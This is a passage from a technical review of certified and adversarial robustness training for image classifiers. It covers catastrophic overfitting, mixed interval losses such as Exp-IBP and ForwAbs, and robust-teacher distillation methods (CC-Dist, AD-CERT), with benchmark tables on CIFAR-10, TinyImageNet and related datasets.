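De Bartolomeis and colleagues then looked for what widens the gap, with CAP as the certified method. They built a dataset of points on two concentric spheres in ten dimensions, where the class is the sphere a point lies on. The difference between the radii is the margin between the classes, which no one can adjust in real images. Three factors made CAP fall further behind adversarial training:

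- **Shape of the region.** They allowed changes only along k random perpendicular directions. As k grows, it becomes likelier that one direction points towards the other class. The gap widened to as much as 25 points of natural and 45 points of adversarial accuracy on the spheres, and to 15 and 5 points on CIFAR-10.
- **Size of the region.** The gap grew steadily with the Euclidean limit on both datasets.
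- **Margin.** Moving the spheres closer together widened the gap to 30 points of natural and 35 points of adversarial accuracy.

All three factors also raised the number of unstable neurons during training. Relaxations are loosest at these neurons, so the enlarged region can cross the boundary between classes and force the network to misclassify some inputs. De Bartolomeis and colleagues acknowledge that they could not vary the number of unstable neurons independently, so their evidence is correlational. The pattern for perturbation size does not hold for IBP with per-pixel limits, which on CIFAR-10 was about ten points behind adversarial training at 2/255 but ahead of it at 8/255.

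### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training is much faster with a one-step attack than with a multi-step one, but it can collapse. In catastrophic overfitting, a network keeps getting better at withstanding the one-step attack, while its accuracy against PGD suddenly drops to almost zero. A network with a single input x between −1 and 1 and a clean input of 0 illustrates how this can happen:

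score gap = 4x − 10·ReLU(x − 0.5) − 1

At the clean input the gap is −1 and rises with slope 4, so the one-step attack jumps to x = 1, where the gap is −2 and the loss is only 0.127. PGD with steps of 0.25 reaches x = 0.5 after two steps, where the gap is +1 and the input is misclassified. Training on the one-step attack makes this worse, because a steeper drop in the gap after x = 0.5 lowers the loss at x = 1 without fixing the error at x = 0.5.

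Interval bound propagation (IBP) does account for the bump. It bounds the gap by 4 − 0 − 1 = +3, which gives a loss of 3.05. Even a small weight on this loss pushes the optimiser to flatten the curve.

De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* with Exp-IBP and MTL-IBP, which are weighted mixtures of the adversarial and interval losses. They had noticed that networks trained with more attack steps have lower interval losses, although adversarial training doesn't optimize for this. They first trained an 18-layer residual network (a network with shortcuts that skip layers) on CIFAR-10 with the fast gradient sign method, the one-step attack most prone to collapse. At ε = 8/255, accuracy against PGD collapsed about halfway through the 30 epochs, and at 24/255 it was zero by the third epoch. Both mixtures prevented the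 collapse at both radii. The team used the test images to choose the smallest mixing weights that prevented collapse, so the experiment shows only that prevention is possible.

At 8/255, Exp-IBP needed a weight of α = 0.03 and MTL-IBP needed α = 0.00000001. Interval bounds explode in deep networks, and the interval loss exceeded 10¹⁷ in the first epoch of one run. Exp-IBP raises the loss to the power α, which turns 10¹⁷ into a factor of about 3. MTL-IBP only multiplies the loss by α, so the interval loss either has almost no effect or dominates the adversarial loss. For MTL-IBP, De Palma and colleagues therefore had to increase α and the radius of the bounds slowly from zero.

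They also proposed a faster penalty, ForwAbs. It starts with the width of the input box and multiplies it by the absolute weights of each layer in turn, as if every ReLU were active. Training adds the output width, times a small coefficient, to the adversarial loss. For the small two-neuron network, the input widths of 2 become 4 at each hidden neuron and 8 at the output, while the IBP interval for the gap is 4 wide. The penalty is looser than IBP but takes only one extra forward pass.

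### Where certified losses match multi-step training

N-FGSM, a more practical one-step attack, first adds random noise from a region twice as wide as the perturbation region. This requires no extra computation and prevents the collapse at moderate radii, but not at large ones. De Palma and colleagues used N-FGSM inside the certified losses and compared the results with PGD training. The table shows natural and adversarial accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 for CNN7 trained for 160 epochs, averaged over five runs.

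| Training | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 77.28 / 37.76 | 62.38 / 7.13 | 57.46 / 0.23 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 79.81 / 37.32 | 64.07 / 18.19 | 49.31 / 11.47 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 77.07 / 40.14 | 58.44 / 21.13 | 39.99 / 15.14 |
| ForwAbs | 74.26 / 37.92 | 46.54 / 17.61 | 30.15 / 14.39 |
| Exp-IBP | 76.30 / 38.44 | 31.30 / 20.72 | 23.03 / 14.79 |
| IBP | 39.37 / 29.43 | 31.65 / 21.72 | 23.51 / 16.73 |

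Exp-IBP resisted attacks better than five-step PGD at every radius, but not as well as ten-step PGD. Pure IBP, which uses no attack in training, beat ten-step PGD by 1.6 points at 24/255. Its 0.6-point lead at 16/255 is within the variation between runs. But IBP lowered natural accuracy, and at 24/255 its network classified fewer than a quarter of clean images correctly, compared with a tenth for random guessing. At 8/255, Exp-IBP with a weight of 0.005 lost only one point of natural accuracy compared with N-FGSM.

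Ten-step PGD is also not the strongest rival, since EDAC resisted attacks better at 8/255 in the CTBENCH comparison.

Certified losses work less well on deeper networks. At a perturbation radius of 24/255 with a 30-epoch schedule, Exp-IBP reached 13.67% adversarial accuracy on an 18-layer network, compared with 15.83% for ten-step PGD. On a five-layer network, Exp-IBP reached 15.26% and PGD 15.28%. Before training, the 18-layer network's interval loss was more than ten billion times that of the shallower networks.

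The advantage disappeared on harder data. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, ten-step PGD reached 6.15% adversarial accuracy at 24/255, compared with 4.31% for ForwAbs and 3.25% for Exp-IBP. The certified losses still prevented the collapse, but stopping N-FGSM training at its best epoch did about as well. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, N-FGSM never collapsed by itself, but adding the MTL-IBP term at 12/255 caused a collapse. De Palma and colleagues attributed this to the loss's extreme sensitivity in deep networks and left that loss out of their later experiments.

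The weights do not transfer well between radii. When the weights were chosen for 24/255, training with the certified losses considerably reduced adversarial accuracy at 12/255. Choosing the weight separately for each radius avoids much of this drop but requires more tuning.

### A robust teacher for internal features

Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (February 2026), Alessandro De Palma used a teacher trained on ten-step PGD attacks, with the same CNN7 architecture as the student. The student imitates the teacher's features, the outputs of its last hidden layer.

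Let tⱼ be the teacher's feature j on the clean image and hⱼ the student's feature on the attacked image. IBP bounds the student's feature over the whole perturbation region between lⱼ and uⱼ. The method, CC-Dist, mixes these values in the same way as CC-IBP mixes score gaps:

aⱼ = (1 − α)hⱼ + αlⱼ and bⱼ = (1 − α)hⱼ + αuⱼ

It then adds a distance to the CC-IBP loss:

loss = CC-IBP loss + β · Σ max[(aⱼ − tⱼ)², (bⱼ − tⱼ)²], with the sum running over all features

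For example, suppose the student's feature is 1 under attack with an IBP interval from 0 to 3, the teacher's feature is 1.5 and α is 0.1. The mixed interval runs from 0.9 to 1.2. Its far end is 0.6 from the teacher's value, so the feature adds 0.6² = 0.36 to the sum. The larger of the squared distances from the teacher's value to the two ends is never less than the square of half the interval's width, so the extra term also penalizes wide intervals, whatever the teacher's value is.

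The table compares CC-Dist with CC-IBP, which was trained with the same code but without the teacher term. Each pair gives natural and certified accuracy (%), averaged over six runs. The last column gives the share of the natural accuracy gap between CC-IBP and the teacher that distillation closed.

| Dataset and ε | Teacher, natural | CC-IBP | CC-Dist | Difference closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.23 | 79.83 / 63.51 | 81.59 / 64.43 | 21% |
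| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.16 | 54.13 / 34.89 | 55.18 / 35.05 | 4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.18 | 41.31 / 26.45 | 43.86 / 27.61 | 43% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 40.30 | 26.41 / 13.56 | 28.62 / 14.12 | 16% |

Versions of the method for SABR, MTL-IBP and IBP-R improved results about as much at the small radii. At 8/255, distillation did not reliably improve SABR or MTL-IBP.

The teachers are much harder to certify than their students. Of the first 500 test images, the verifier certified 1.2% for the CIFAR-10 teacher at 2/255 and 64.4% for its student. The TinyImageNet teacher had the highest percentage of any teacher, 17.4%, compared with 32.6% for its student. Raising β on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 steadily increased natural and adversarial accuracy, but certified accuracy rose and then fell, much as it does when α is lowered.

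The comparison with CC-IBP was reasonably fair. On CIFAR-10, both methods used the α and weight penalty already published for CC-IBP. On the two larger datasets, De Palma lowered α for CC-IBP until certified accuracy began to fall, which improved on its published results. Distillation still got extra tuning, because he trained several teachers and kept the one that produced the best student. He did all the tuning on the test images, which probably inflates the measured gains a little, but a gain of 2.5 points on TinyImageNet is several times the variation between runs.

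### A robust teacher for the outputs

In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (June 2026), Matteo Melis and colleagues distilled the teacher's class probabilities. Their loss, AD-CERT, is

(1 − α) · KL(teacher on the clean image ‖ student on the attacked image) + α · IBP loss

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. AD-CERT replaces the adversarial loss in MTL-IBP with this term.

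The replacement gives training a finite target. The ordinary adversarial loss keeps falling however far the right class's score moves ahead, whereas the distilled loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the teacher's. With two classes and a teacher that gives the right one 80%, this happens when the right class's score is ln 4, or about 1.39, above the other's. An uncertified image has a lower interval loss when the scores are small, so a finite target may ease the conflict between the two terms.

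The student needs to match the teacher on attacked inputs. In a test on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with no interval loss, a student that matched the teacher only on clean images reached 89.89% natural accuracy but only 30.72% adversarial accuracy. A student that matched it on attacked images reached 88.64% natural and 73.62% adversarial accuracy.

Melis and colleagues built on the CTBENCH code and took the MTL-IBP scores from the CTBENCH study. Each pair below gives natural and certified accuracy (%).

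| Dataset and ε | MTL-IBP | AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.18 / 98.37 | 99.25 / 98.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.74 / 93.90 | 98.85 / 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.21 / 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 53.69 / 35.84 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 35.97 / 27.73 | 40.06 / 28.19 |

The two columns differ in tuning and in the verifier used. On TinyImageNet, Melis and colleagues lowered α, gave the robust loss more weight and widened the region the attack searches, but did not retune MTL-IBP in the same way. The four-point gain in natural accuracy therefore cannot be credited to the teacher alone. They also certified their networks with α,β-CROWN, while the CTBENCH scores came from MN-BaB.

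A fairer test at 8/255 repeated both methods with three seeds. AD-CERT averaged 35.78% certified accuracy and MTL-IBP 35.05%, with a standard deviation of 0.90 points for MTL-IBP. Using a teacher trained only on clean images gave 35.37% in a single run, so some of the small gain may come from softer targets rather than the teacher's robustness.

The comparison between the two distillation methods is even less equal. Melis and colleagues reran CC-Dist with AD-CERT's settings on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and certified 59.80% of images, against 65.20% for AD-CERT, which distills outputs. The published figure for CC-Dist was 64.60%, so most of AD-CERT's apparent 5.4-point advantage comes from the 4.8-point drop between CC-Dist's published result and the rerun. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning could narrow the gap. CC-Dist had higher natural accuracy than AD-CERT in both the published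 results and the rerun.

### The objective's share and the optimiser's share

CC-Dist students have the same architecture as the CC-IBP baseline and beat it in natural and certified accuracy at the small radii. The baseline therefore lost more accuracy than provable robustness requires. Better guidance during training recovered about a fifth of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and over two-fifths on TinyImageNet.

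Careful tuning can produce gains similar to those from distillation. In Kaulen and colleagues' search for better settings, SABR without a teacher came close to CC-Dist on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and the best MTL-IBP network on TinyImageNet certified about 2.5 percentage points more of the images than AD-CERT. Neither distillation study searched as widely, so the gains from a teacher and from better settings might add up, or they might overlap.

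Distillation also changes the loss, which makes it harder to tell whether the objective or the optimiser limits the baseline. Measuring the CC-IBP loss of both networks would distinguish the two. If the student's loss were lower, the baseline's optimiser must have missed weights with a lower loss. If it were higher, the CC-IBP loss would be a poor guide to accuracy, and a better optimiser would not help.

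At 8/255, the evidence points more towards the objective. The teacher was 24 points more accurate than the CC-IBP network on clean images, and distillation closed one point of that gap. The teacher's quality also hardly mattered. Melis and colleagues tried four teachers whose adversarial accuracy ranged from 35.93% to 42.55%, and the certified accuracy of their AD-CERT students stayed between 35.21% and 35.84%. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limits at this radius, where SortNet remains ahead.
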